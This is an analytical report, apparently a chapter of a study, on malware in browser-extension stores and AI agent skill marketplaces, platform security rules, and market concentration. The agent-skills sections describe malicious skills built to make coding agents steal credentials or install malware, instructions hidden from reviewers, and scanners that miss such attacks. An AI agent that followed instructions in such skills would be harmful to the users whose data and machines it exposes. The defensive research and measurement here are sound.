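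The 10% measures what attackers attempted, and a visitor to the store faced a risk far below one in ten. Arce's model requires separating attempts from successes. A small share of listings can also reach many people. Google stopped about 99% of the malicious listings early, but the remaining 1% reached about as many people as live in Spain.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses data from ChromeStats, an outside archive that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020, and counts an extension as malware if Google labeled it that way when removing it. Between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions as malware, about 4% of the 253,000 in the data. Those extensions had 280 million users between them, although a person with three of them counts three times. The 280 million can't be converted into a share of all users, because it adds up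 removals over nearly three years, while the 1.6 billion active users of all extensions were counted at one moment.

The average malicious extension stayed in the store for 380 days after its last update, and one lasted eight and a half years. This is consistent with Google's figure of 25 minutes, which is a median that includes every extension Google caught almost at once. The 380 days is an average counted from the last update, and a few very old extensions pull it up.

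Users gave little sign of noticing the malware. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 4.997 out of 5 for malicious extensions and 5 for harmless ones. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings. This is a problem for the theory that attacks drive people away, because users who cannot tell that an extension is stealing from them have no reason to leave until someone tells them.

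Google's malware label is an imperfect measure. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, a workshop paper from February 2026, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass found that 72% of all removals from the Chrome store between 2022 and 2025 had no published reason, so some malware may have been removed without the label. They also found 104 extensions that reappeared after Google had removed them as malware.

The researchers mainly studied whether one vetted store acts on malware that another has found. They started from 6,000 extensions available in both Google's store and Microsoft's store for the Edge browser, each apparently published by the same developer in both. Google had removed 79 of these as malware. The researchers inspected the Edge version by hand if Microsoft had never removed it and its code closely matched the Chrome version. They confirmed 13 malicious extensions with about 150,500 users.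 Eleven, with almost 134,000 users, were still available when the study period ended in March 2025, on average 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome version.

Microsoft's store had under 28,000 extensions in December 2025 and Google's had nearly 200,000, so the result fits the idea that vetting favours larger stores. But the study cannot rank the two stores, because its search began with Google's removals. It could not have found malware that Microsoft caught and Google missed, since Microsoft does not publish its reasons for removing extensions. The study does suggest that a store could find more malware by checking a competitor's removal list, without merging or growing. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still available and still malicious, and within a day Microsoft had confirmed and removed five. Google had already published that it considered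 the Chrome versions malware, so Microsoft could have learned of them from Google's list.

### Agent skills

Skill marketplaces are much closer to fully open, and their malware counts range from about one skill in 600 to one in eight. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports the security firm's audit of ClawHub and a repeat in mid-February. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covers an audit by Snyk, another security firm. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET, an antivirus maker, scanned a far larger collection. Academic researchers examined 98,380 skills from two community registries and counted only those they had confirmed to behave maliciously.

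| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Academic behaviour check | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Timing explains part of the spread in rates. Koi examined ClawHub when the marketplace was young and the ClawHavoc campaign was under way. The 341 malicious skills it found would have been 0.5% of the 67,000 skills that ClawHub listed in May. As a catalogue grows, the rate can fall even while the number of malicious skills rises. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious tools, but this may not mean that the rate rose.

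The amount of malware a scan reports depends as much on the definition as on the timing. ESET called about 25,000 skills suspicious, eight times as many as it called malicious. Snyk found a critical issue in 13.4% of its sample, seven times the share it confirmed as malicious. An honest but careless author can create a critical issue, for example by telling the agent to read a password file directly. Such a flaw may harm users, but it is not evidence that attackers are using the marketplace.

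Some widely quoted counts of malicious skills are reported without the total number of skills they were drawn from. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays a count from the security firm Acronis, and another firm, Antiy, has reported a campaign of 1,184. Adding these to Koi's total would probably count many skills twice, because several of the firms examined the same marketplace and may have found the same campaign. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to the service. These submissions are not a representative sample of any marketplace, since people tend to submit what they already suspect.

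Most of these firms also sell protection against the malware they count. Even without exaggeration, this can bias the published figures upward, because a firm that finds little malware has less reason to publish. Outsiders often cannot check the work. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *MalSkillBench* that Snyk and Antiy published counts and summaries but withheld the skills themselves. The academic count has the strictest definition and the lowest rate, but it must have missed skills whose harmful behaviour never appeared during testing.

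A few people produced most of the malicious listings. A single actor accounted for 54% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and traced 569 of them, or 81%, to two accounts. In the Chrome store, one developer was also responsible for 1,041 of the extensions that Google removed as malware, a tenth of the total. The rate of malware per listing therefore depends mostly on how active a few uploaders are. Limits on accounts might remove much of the visible malware without closing the marketplace, at least until the uploaders found new accounts.

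A small number of malicious listings can account for many installs. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of dangerous skill variants and that one family had 1.7 million downloads. A few dozen listings would be a tiny fraction of a directory such as skills.sh, which listed 1.3 million skills in October 2026. The downloads may represent fewer than 1.7 million people, since an agent can install the same skill repeatedly and the ClawHavoc attackers are known to have inflated their counters.

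Counts of malware samples can also be a misleading guide to harm. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 malware samples with some link to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. These samples were not marketplace components, so the 3% rate cannot be applied to skills. Unit 42's own report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), credits existing behavioural detection with stopping AI-written code before it runs, and Palo Alto Networks sells that kind of detection.

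None of the counts in the table compares an open skill marketplace with a vetted one under the same definition, so they cannot show how much malware openness adds. The rates also do not carry over to other AI components. On npm and PyPI, the share of listings that are malicious would understate the risk to users, because a few poisoned versions of trusted packages can lead to more installs than thousands of newly uploaded fakes, as happened within hours with LiteLLM and TanStack. On ClawHub, that share may overstate the risk, because two accounts uploaded hundreds of near-copies. Counts of flawed MCP servers and suspicious Hugging Face models need similar caution, because a security flaw is not an attack and a suspicious model file harms no one if nobody loads it.

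### How well scanners tell bad skills from good ones

If vetting were easy, an open marketplace could adopt it and lose its disadvantage. To test how well vetting works, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The malicious set contains the 703 skills from ClawHub, 27 test samples and 3,214 skills the researchers generated. They kept a generated skill only if a real coding agent, running in an isolated environment, carried out the harm the skill was meant to cause. They then ran nine scanners in twelve configurations.

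| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry (full mode) | 98.4% | 937 of 4,000 (23%) |
| Cisco (with a language model) | 92.7% | 1,465 of 4,000 (37%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 of 4,000 (16%) |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 of 4,000 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 of 4,000 (0.1%) |

The scanners that catch most attacks also raise the most false alarms. Guo and colleagues trace this to the fact that installing a helper program or asking for an access token may be a normal step in one skill and theft in another, and only the skill's purpose distinguishes the two. Scanners that use a language model to assess that purpose often flag harmless skills. Scanners that look for known signs of malware rarely flag harmless skills but miss attacks that consist of ordinary-looking instructions.

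False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real marketplace than in the benchmark, because half of the benchmark's skills are malicious and nearly all real ones are harmless. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 300 are malicious, which is close to ESET's rate. Sentry's scanner would catch about 295 of them but also flag about 23,400 harmless skills, so only one flag in 80 would be right. If reviewing each flag cost $50 in staff time, the marketplace would pay nearly $1.2 million to clear them all. VirusTotal would flag only about 100 harmless skills, but it would catch just 65 malicious ones. A real marketplace's harmless skills may be easier or harder to judge than the benchmark's, but Sentry's false-alarm rate would have to fall a great deal before most of its flags were right.

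Checking flags therefore costs more as the catalogue grows, even when the scan itself is cheap. A vetted store can reduce this vetting cost by listing fewer components, an advantage that comes from being selective rather than large.

The ranking of the scanners also changes with the test. On the 703 skills from ClawHub alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rises from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. Nearly 87% of those skills try to deliver ordinary malware, which antivirus engines can recognise. VirusTotal catches 99.3% of that group but only 9.1% of the skills that steal credentials. A marketplace that relied on it would do well against the attackers of early 2026 but poorly if attackers changed their approach. The ClawHub set contains few attacks of other kinds, including just 33 for credential theft, so the detection rates for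 those kinds are rough.

Running several scanners together does not settle how much malware a marketplace carries, because their findings mostly don't overlap. ClawHub and skills.sh both use several scanners, and *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the public reports of four scanners on 386 skills that appeared in both marketplaces. It sorted findings by how the supposed attack would work, and 79.9% of the pairs of skill and attack type appeared in only one scanner's reports. In a separate test of three scanners on 317 skills labeled malicious in MalSkillBench, the figure was 82.4%.

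One example from Gao and colleagues is a skill that sends voice messages and passes an access token to a script. Snyk's scanner rated this a serious risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, flagged a lack of user warnings but passed the skill, and the other two scanners passed it with no matching finding. The disagreement does not show which scanner was right. Each may find real problems that the others miss, in which case a marketplace gains by combining them, or each may produce its own false alarms, in which case combining them produces more. The sample is also selective, because Gao and colleagues began with 1,082 candidates and kept only the skills for which all four reports existed.

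A small test outside the laboratory gave results similar to the benchmark's. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at the firm Workloft. It produced 276 findings that it rated high or critical. They read every one and found no malware. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 were false alarms, some of them about the firm's own security tools. The scanner then blocked nine of ten malicious skills they had planted. Ten is too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the same people wrote the malicious skills and ran the test. The 269 false alarms are better evidence, because they came from components that the firm used or might have installed.

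### A planted skill

Benchmarks test scanners, but a marketplace's vetting also includes its reviewers and rules. In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested the whole process by publishing a harmless skill. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and AIR says it reached 26,000 agents.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, re-examined the test in September and separated what AIR had reported from what he could check. He found the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub. The figure of 26,000 is AIR's own, and AIR sells security products. Hoppe warned that the same kind of attack still worked three months later.

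A harmless skill should pass a malware scan, so a benchmark would not count this pass as a scanner error. The more important finding is that an unknown publisher could get a skill accepted into popular marketplaces and, if AIR's count is right, onto thousands of machines. AIR also advertised the skill, which a patient attacker could do too. One skill can show that this route is open, but it cannot give a pass rate. Estimating how much more an open marketplace lets through than a vetted store would require submitting many such skills to both.

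## What happened when platforms changed their rules

Researchers can test the claim better with rule changes than with malware counts, because they can compare abuse and market shares before and after a known date. Google, Mozilla and Apple have all changed their rules, but they have seldom published the data needed for a proper comparison.

### Chrome's store-only rule

Until 2014, developers could offer Chrome extensions on any website, and installers for other Windows programs could add extensions to the browser. In May 2014, Google limited Chrome on Windows to extensions from its own store and disabled those already installed from elsewhere. Jagpal and colleagues wrote that abuse outside the store had led to the change. Developers could still load their own test copies, and companies could still install private extensions on their employees' computers.

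A year later, Chromium Blog's *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (2015) reported "a 75% drop in customer support help requests for uninstalling unwanted extensions". This figure doesn't measure the change in malware, because users have no reason to ask for help with an extension that steals their passwords without their noticing. The rule would also have cut requests automatically, because nobody needs help removing an extension that Chrome has already switched off. Google gave no starting number and no figure for Mac users, who would have made a good comparison group because the rule did not yet cover them.

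The figure allows a rough estimate of the store's share of the requests. If requests rose and fell with the number of unwanted extensions, and the rule stopped every extension from outside the store, then the remaining quarter of requests came from extensions in the store. Some outside extensions still got through, so the store's share was probably smaller than a quarter.

Unwanted extensions got past Chrome's store-only rule because Google had exempted the developer channel, an early-release version meant for programmers. Malicious software began forcing ordinary users onto that version, and in May 2015 Google closed the exemption and announced that the rule would extend to Macs. Attackers also used inline installation, a feature from 2011 that let people add a store extension by clicking a button on the developer's own site. Chromium Blog's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation*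 (August 2015) described an ad that looked like a software update but installed an extension. Fifteen months after the store-only rule began, the post still called unwanted and deceptively installed extensions a leading cause of user complaints. Google disabled inline installation for extensions linked to deceptive sites and ads, then ended it altogether in 2018.

Malware also continued to appear in the store. gHacks' *75 million Chrome users have installed these malicious extensions* describes 32 malicious extensions found in a sample of about 1,600, and Google removed more than 10,000 extensions between 2020 and 2023. These figures can't show whether the rule reduced malware overall, because there is no comparable count from before 2014. At most, they support the conclusion that attackers who lost one route found others, and that fewer people complained to Google in the meantime.

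Google made its store the only ordinary source of extensions for Chrome on Windows, so rival sources lost their whole share of that market. Anyone could still publish in the store for a small registration fee, and Hsu, Tran and Fass later counted 253,000 extensions there over three years.

### Signing in Firefox

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, faced the same problem but restricted its platform less. In February 2015 it announced that every Firefox extension would need Mozilla's digital signature, a code the browser checks before running the extension. Mozilla objected to extensions that changed people's home pages and search settings or put advertising into web pages without consent. It had been blocking these one at a time, but their makers evaded the blocks by changing the extensions' identifiers.

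Firefox began warning users about unsigned extensions in 2015. From August 2016, the standard version refused to run them and had no setting to override this. Developers could still distribute extensions from a private website, but had to send the files to Mozilla for signing first. Versions for developers and large organisations kept a way to turn the check off.

Mozilla thus gained a veto over extensions without making its own store the only place to get them. The Chrome rule had combined the two, but Mozilla's approach shows that an owner can trace and block bad publishers without closing other distribution routes. For a period between the two rules, Chrome on Windows had closed its outside route and Firefox had not. Comparing complaints about the two browsers in those months would have tested the Chrome rule far better than a single before-and-after figure. The long-run effect of signing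 on abuse is harder to isolate because Mozilla also dropped its old extension system in November 2017, which removed many older extensions whether or not they were safe.

The signing rule also created a risk. In May 2019 one of the certificates behind Mozilla's signatures expired, and Firefox disabled nearly all of its users' extensions, including those used for privacy and security. Mozilla released a fix within days. Brolley and colleagues treat a common security system as a single point of failure, and this one failed because of an administrative mistake, without an attack.

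### Manifest V3 and ad blockers

Manifest V3 is the current version of Chrome's rules for what an extension may do. Google proposed it in late 2018 and finished switching off extensions built for the previous version in mid-2025. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could examine each request a page made, such as one for an advert or a tracking script, and use its own code to decide whether to block it. Under the new rules, it gives the browser a list of patterns in advance, and the browser does the blocking. Manifest V3 also bans extensions from running code they download after installation, so that reviewers can see everything that will run.

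Google's stated reasons were security, privacy and speed. In 2019 it said that 42% of malicious extensions used the old request-blocking interface, but using it is a sign of malice only if a smaller share of harmless extensions did so. Under the new rules, most extensions can no longer block requests but can still watch them, so a spying extension loses less than an ad blocker does. The ban on downloaded code has a clearer security benefit.

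Ad-block developers expected their products to get much worse, and they pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos tested this in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) by running old and new versions of four ad blockers on the same websites. The new versions showed no statistically significant loss in blocking adverts or trackers, and some blocked slightly more trackers. This was partly because Google had raised its limits on the number of blocking rules after the developers objected.

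A test at one point in time can miss a slower harm. If the lists inside an extension change mainly through new versions, which the store must review, an ad blocker may react more slowly when advertisers change their methods. Users also lost some choice because the developer of uBlock Origin, which had more than 30 million Chrome users, did not convert the full program and offered a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite. Google therefore changed what its independent suppliers could make, but the measurements do not show that it drove them out or took over their work. The study measured only blocking, so it does not show whether malware became rarer.

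### Android's check on developers' identity

Google's newest change, which covers far more people, would allow Android phones to install only apps whose developers have registered with Google. Frey, a Google vice president, announced it in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025), citing attacks on people's financial data and criminals who anonymously publish convincing fake apps. She compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening, because Google would confirm who the developer is without reviewing the app.

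The check works in four steps:

1. The developer opens an account and gives a legal name, address, email address and phone number. An organisation also supplies a D-U-N-S number, a standard business identifier, and verifies its website. According to TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification* (2026), some developers must show government identification. There is a $25 fee.
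2. The developer registers each app and proves ownership of it. Every Android app carries a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the developer submits a copy of the app signed with that key.
3. Google installs a background program, Android Developer Verifier, on users' phones through its system updates.
4. When someone tries to install an app, this program checks whether the app belongs to a verified developer. If it does not, the normal installation stops.

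The check applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. According to F-Droid, as cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026), these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. The check does not apply to phones running versions of Android without Google's services, such as LineageOS, a free system that volunteers maintain.

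### The ways around the check

Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without a fee or identity document. Google (2026) first capped these accounts at 20 devices, but *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it had raised the cap to 50 by November. A teacher could share an app with a class under this cap, but someone with 500 users would have to register fully.

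Programmers can install any app from a computer without waiting by using Android Debug Bridge, a testing tool. Everyone else has to use what Google calls the advanced flow. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user opens the phone's developer options, switches on the setting for apps from unverified developers, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The user can then return to the setting and allow these apps for seven days or indefinitely.

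The wait makes sense against fraud in which a caller pretends to be from a bank and talks the victim through installing an app. A restart may interrupt the call, and a day's delay gives the victim time to ask someone. The wait does much less against malware that users install without such pressure, especially once they have chosen to allow unverified apps indefinitely.

Google announced in August 2025 that any app installed on a certified device in the first countries would have to come from a verified developer. It added the advanced flow later, after talking to developers, so the objections softened the rule, though many people still disliked it. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an Android Authority poll in which 82% of respondents called the advanced flow overkill or said that it made Android less open. Readers of an Android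 news site are more likely than most owners to install apps by hand, so the poll is a poor guide to public opinion. The supporters Frey quoted, including Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, had their own reasons to put fraud first.

### Google's malware ratio

Google's main evidence is a comparison of malware from internet sideloading with malware from Google Play. Frey wrote that Google's analysis had found more than 50 times as much from sideloading. In March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* put the ratio at over 90.

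Neither statement defines malware or specifies whether the figure refers to apps, installs or phones. *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, the 2020 study of 12 million Android devices, found manual installs about 20 times as risky as installs from Google Play, but it counted adware and other nuisances along with malware. The findings point in the same direction, and the difference in size may come from the definitions.

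The rise from 50 to 90 could reflect a safer Google Play rather than more dangerous sideloading. If 1% of sideloaded apps were malicious in both years while the rate on Google Play fell from 0.02% to 0.011%, the ratio would go from 50 to about 91, even though the risk from sideloading stayed the same. Android Authority's *Android security gets aggressive as Google bans thousands of developers* (2026) reports that Google blocked 1.75 million harmful apps and banned 80,000 malicious developer accounts on Play in 2025.

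Google has required identity verification on Play since 2023, and Frey wrote that it had helped to stop anonymous abuse there. Yet criminals were still opening accounts two years later. The figure of 80,000 banned accounts does not show how many had passed the identity check, so the check may stop most criminals or very few.

### F-Droid's objections

The sharpest criticism has come from F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps. It reviews each app's source code, builds the app itself and usually signs the result with its own key. F-Droid wrote in September 2025 that it could not make volunteer developers register with Google, and that registering their apps in its own name would amount to seizing the exclusive right to distribute them. It predicted that the rule would end the project as its users knew it.

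Google already scans certified phones through Play Protect, which disables known malware whatever its source. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware*, published in July 2026, F-Droid argues that developer verification does nothing to stop a first offence and at best slows down an attacker Google has already caught, who must then create or buy another account. F-Droid suggests that Play Protect could examine new apps with powerful permissions more closely, or that users could choose among several bodies that vouch for developers.

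Evidence from other marketplaces suggests that repeat offenders matter a good deal. Two accounts were behind 81% of the malicious ClawHub skills that Guo, Jia and colleagues collected, and one developer was behind a tenth of the malware that Google removed from the Chrome store. Even so, coming back may cost too little to deter them. If an attacker pays $225 for the fee and a stolen identity, and the app reaches 5,000 phones before Google removes it, verification has added less than five cents per phone to the attacker's costs. Verification would hurt attackers who spread thousands of cheap apps more than those who run one successful fraud.

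F-Droid also objects to the contract that developers sign, which lets Google end their access if they distribute malware but doesn't define the word. It gives the example of ad blockers, which it says Google has long banned from Play and has sometimes classed as malware. F-Droid argues that Google could use a security power against software that harms its business. This concern is about what Google might do in the future, and Google says that developers will keep the same freedom to distribute their apps as before. F-Droid concludes that the rule is "about consolidating power". The LineageOS project took a more cautious view, which Holwerda (2026) quotes with approval in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification*. It held that two things "can be true at once": the fraud is real, and the restriction on developers is convenient.

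### Since 30 September

The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, which together have about 580 million people. The first phase is much narrower than originally planned. In a note added to its March post on 29 September, Google limited it to participating stores, which are Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Pogorelec reports that the rollout to all countries will begin with the same seven distributors in January 2027 and extend to sideloaded apps and open-source registries over several months.

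The first phase therefore provides little evidence about Google's malware ratio, because the ratio concerns sideloaded apps and the phase covers stores that already vet the apps they list. The change was even smaller for Google Play, whose developers already had to verify their identities. If malware fell in the four countries this autumn, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the rule.

Ars Technica saw no trouble after the launch, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Coverage of the November announcement includes registration figures but no figures for malware or fraud in the four countries. Google says developers have registered millions of apps, which make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Much of this registration required no decision by developers because, according to Google, Google Play automatically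 registers 99% of its developers' apps.

The 99% figure means the rule affects under 1% of installs, but both the harm and the independent developers may be concentrated in that small share. In the 2020 study, manual installs were only 0.7% of all installs but 10.5% of the unwanted ones. Manual installs and installs of unregistered apps may not overlap much, since a registered app can also be installed by hand. Still, the rule could remove a large part of the malware, a large part of the hobbyist software, or both.

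Based on the same figure, Google Play's share of installs would rise by less than one percentage point even if every unregistered app vanished tomorrow and all its users turned to Play. But the loss would fall heavily on a few suppliers, and F-Droid is the most exposed. It was still investing in September, when *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) described a complete rewrite of its app. Google has since published instructions for registering apps that open-source registries distribute. The first real test of F-Droid's prediction of its own end will come in 2027. Even then, a decline may be hard to measure because F-Droid deliberately keeps no count of its users.

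### Opening the iPhone in Europe

Apple, by contrast, made a closed platform more open, which helps separate the effect of closure from the other reasons a big store is popular. The EU's Digital Markets Act required Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other stores, which it did in March 2024. Apple warned that the change would expose users to more malware and fraud, and it kept several controls.

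Every app in a rival store still has to pass notarisation, Apple's check for malware, basic function and accurate description. The company that runs a rival store needed Apple's approval and, at first, a bank guarantee of one million euros. Developers who accepted the new terms owed 50 cents for each yearly install beyond the first million, so the developer of a free app with ten million EU installs would have owed 4.5 million euros a year. The operator of a rival store owed the fee from the store's first install.

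AltStore PAL, a small independent store, opened in April 2024, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, opened its own in August. Epic had hoped for 100 million new mobile users by the end of that year but reported 29 million installs, including those on Android phones worldwide. Setapp Mobile, a subscription store from the Ukrainian software firm MacPaw, closed in February 2026, within two years of opening. MacPaw blamed Apple's complex and changing business terms. Public data do not give rival stores' share of EU iPhone installs, but Epic's missed target and Setapp Mobile's closure are not signs of a large shift toward them.

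Epic's figures also show how much of this came from friction. Epic complained that Apple's long installation process and warning screens drove people away, and said 65% of those who began installing its store gave up. After Apple shortened the process in 2025, Epic said the figure fell to 25%. Epic was in a legal dispute with Apple and had an interest in the comparison, but the change was quick and large. Android's advanced flow includes a restart and a 24-hour wait, so it could easily lose more people than Apple's original screens did.

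The best-known disputes over the new stores have concerned content and Apple's control over distribution. In February 2025 AltStore PAL listed a pornography app that Apple had notarised but would not have allowed in its own store, and Apple said that such apps endangered children. Later that year Apple withdrew a torrent app developer's right to distribute through rival stores. The opening to rival stores shows that one can operate under a platform owner's security check without taking many users from the owner's store. Because Apple kept notarising apps throughout, it does not show what would happen to malware if Apple stopped checking them.

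### Openness and the number of phone makers

The cases so far concern who may publish components for a platform. Openness also affects the firms that build products on a platform. In *Rivalry enablers in ecosystems*, a statistical study across many countries, Giachetti (2026) asks whether an open operating system leads to less concentration among phone and tablet makers.

For each of 190 countries and each year from 2009 to 2019, Giachetti identifies the leading operating system from web-traffic data and classifies it by how freely device makers could use and alter it. Apple's system is the most closed, because only Apple may install it. Nokia's Symbian, which other makers could license for a fee, is in between, and Android is the most open. He compares the system's openness with concentration among device makers, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1.

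Device makers were less concentrated where the dominant operating system was more open. Giachetti attributes this to the cost of entry. At the end of the 2000s, makers paid roughly $5 to $10 per phone to license Symbian or Microsoft's system, while Android was free and they could adapt it. As he predicted, the effect was stronger where regulators acted more vigorously against dominant platforms and weaker where consumers had more money to spend.

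Part of the result follows from arithmetic. If Apple's system has 60% of use in a country, Apple makes all of those devices and alone contributes 0.36 to the index. If Android has 60% and six makers share it equally, together they contribute only 0.06. The finding still matters, because closing a system to other makers is what puts all of its devices in one company's hands. But the study mainly shows how vertical integration affects a market, and it does not examine security. Google's new rule leaves phone makers as free to use Android as before, so the study gives no reason to expect that rule to reduce their number.

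Like npm, Android is open at one level and concentrated at another. Many firms make Android phones, but one company leads development of the system and its main store. An AI market could develop the same way if many firms built products on a few open-weight models or on one shared protocol.

### Control without much movement in share

Judged by the definitions of gatekeeping and market concentration, most of these changes are gatekeeping. The table sets out the evidence for each.

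| Change | Control the owner gained or kept | Measured effect on abuse | Effect on market shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's store-only rule, 2014 | Sole ordinary source of extensions | 75% fewer requests for help; malware persisted in the store | Outside sources lost their share on Windows; supply stayed large |
| Firefox signing, 2015-16 | Veto over every extension | Hard to separate from later changes | Outside distribution continued |
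| Manifest V3, 2018-25 | Limits on what extensions can do | Not tested; ad blocking held up | Ad blockers survived, some in reduced form |
| Android verification, 2026 | Identity check on developers, including those in rival stores | None reported yet | Under one point of installs at stake so far |
| Rival iPhone stores, 2024 | Apple still checks every app | Untestable while Apple's checks continue | Small uptake |

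Chrome's 2014 rule produced the only clear change in share. It changed where people got extensions but did not reduce the number of people making them. Zittrain expected frightened users to choose locked-down products, whereas Google removed the alternative for everyone, including those who would have kept using it. In all four cases of tightening, the platform owner acted and users had little say. The owner's incentives therefore matter more than users' fear, and the same malware could lead to a closed market under one owner and an open one under another, as the difference between the Chrome and Firefox rules shows.

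Android's wider rollout could be the best test yet, because the rule will take effect at different times for different sources and countries over several months. A security vendor with logs like those in the 2020 study could compare manual installs, infections and the use of small stores between places where the rule applies and similar places where it does not yet apply. The baseline data would have to come from before January 2027, while the rule still excludes sideloaded apps.

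## Market shares after security pressure

Studies of component marketplaces seldom measure market shares. Researchers have measured them in website naming, email and the outside code that websites load, three other internet services that came under pressure from attackers or lawmakers. The largest suppliers gained share in all three, though most of the gain in outside code faded within months. Most of these studies cannot separate the effect of security from the effects of cost and convenience. The best evidence for separating them comes from monthly records of naming services around an attack in 2016, and from repeated scans of websites as the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018.

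### Two ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of websites that the few largest suppliers serve. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all suppliers' market shares. The two can move in opposite directions when customers use several suppliers at once, as people who assemble AI systems usually do.

Suppose ten websites buy from four suppliers. Supplier A serves eight of them, B six, C four and D two, which makes 20 contracts. The shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A new law then makes every supplier a legal risk, and the websites cut back until A has seven contracts, B four, C two and D one. The shares of these 14 contracts are 50%, 28.6%, 14.3% and 7.1%, and the index rises to about 3,570.

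Supplier A lost a customer and now serves 70% of the websites instead of 80%. The index still rose by 19% because the smaller suppliers lost proportionally more. If every supplier had lost the same proportion, the index would have stayed at 3,000. A rise in the index after a shock therefore doesn't mean that the big suppliers grew.

### Website naming after the attack on Dyn

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address of its server. A website can run its own DNS servers or pay a provider to run them. On 21 October 2016, attackers used a network of infected cameras and other connected devices to flood one provider, Dyn, with requests, making Netflix, Twitter and many other sites unreachable for hours.

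In *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) identified the DNS providers that the 100,000 most visited websites of December 2016 used then and in 2020. They did the same for content delivery networks, which store copies of a site's pages close to its visitors, and for the authorities that issue the certificates behind encrypted connections.

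| Service | Providers that together serve 80% of sites using the service, 2016 and 2020 | Share of all sites relying on the top three, 2016 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2,705 and 54 | 29.3% and 40% |
| Content delivery | 3 and 5 | 20.8% and 18.6% |
| Certificates | 5 and 3 | 26% and 46% |

The fall from 2,705 naming providers to 54 exaggerates the change. If the fifty largest providers go from 75% of sites to 80%, the number needed to reach 80% can drop from thousands to fifty, because the last few percentage points previously came from providers with one or two sites each. The top-three share is a steadier measure, and it rose by about 11 points.

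About 10.7% of the websites switched from running their own naming service to relying on a single outside provider, while 6% did the reverse. Kashaf and colleagues suggest that smaller sites cannot afford their own infrastructure and that using two providers is hard to set up. Digitopoly's *The Aftermath of the Dyn DDOS Attack* (2019) attributes the concentration to the skill of professional firms that provide the service at scale, and neither explanation involves fear of attack.

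The study can't fully measure the attack's effect because its first snapshot dates from about two months afterward, when any customers who left Dyn at once had already gone. Dyn's share of the 100,000 sites fell from 2% to 0.6% over the next three years. In 2020 it was still the most common provider among the top 100 sites, with 17% of them, but only 2% relied on it alone.

*Evidence of Decreasing Internet Entropy* (Bates, Bowers and colleagues, 2018) tracked the DNS providers of the top 1,000 US sites every month from November 2011 to May 2017. The concentration index rose about 6.9-fold in a nearly straight line. The attack came seven months before the end of this period, so it cannot have caused most of the rise. The share of sites that relied entirely on outside DNS providers doubled from 32.9% to 65.7%, as part of a wider move to cloud services.

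The size of the increase depends on the weighting. When Bates and colleagues weighted sites by traffic, the index rose only 21%, from 795 to 964, because Google and other very large sites run their own naming services and count for much more in that weighting.

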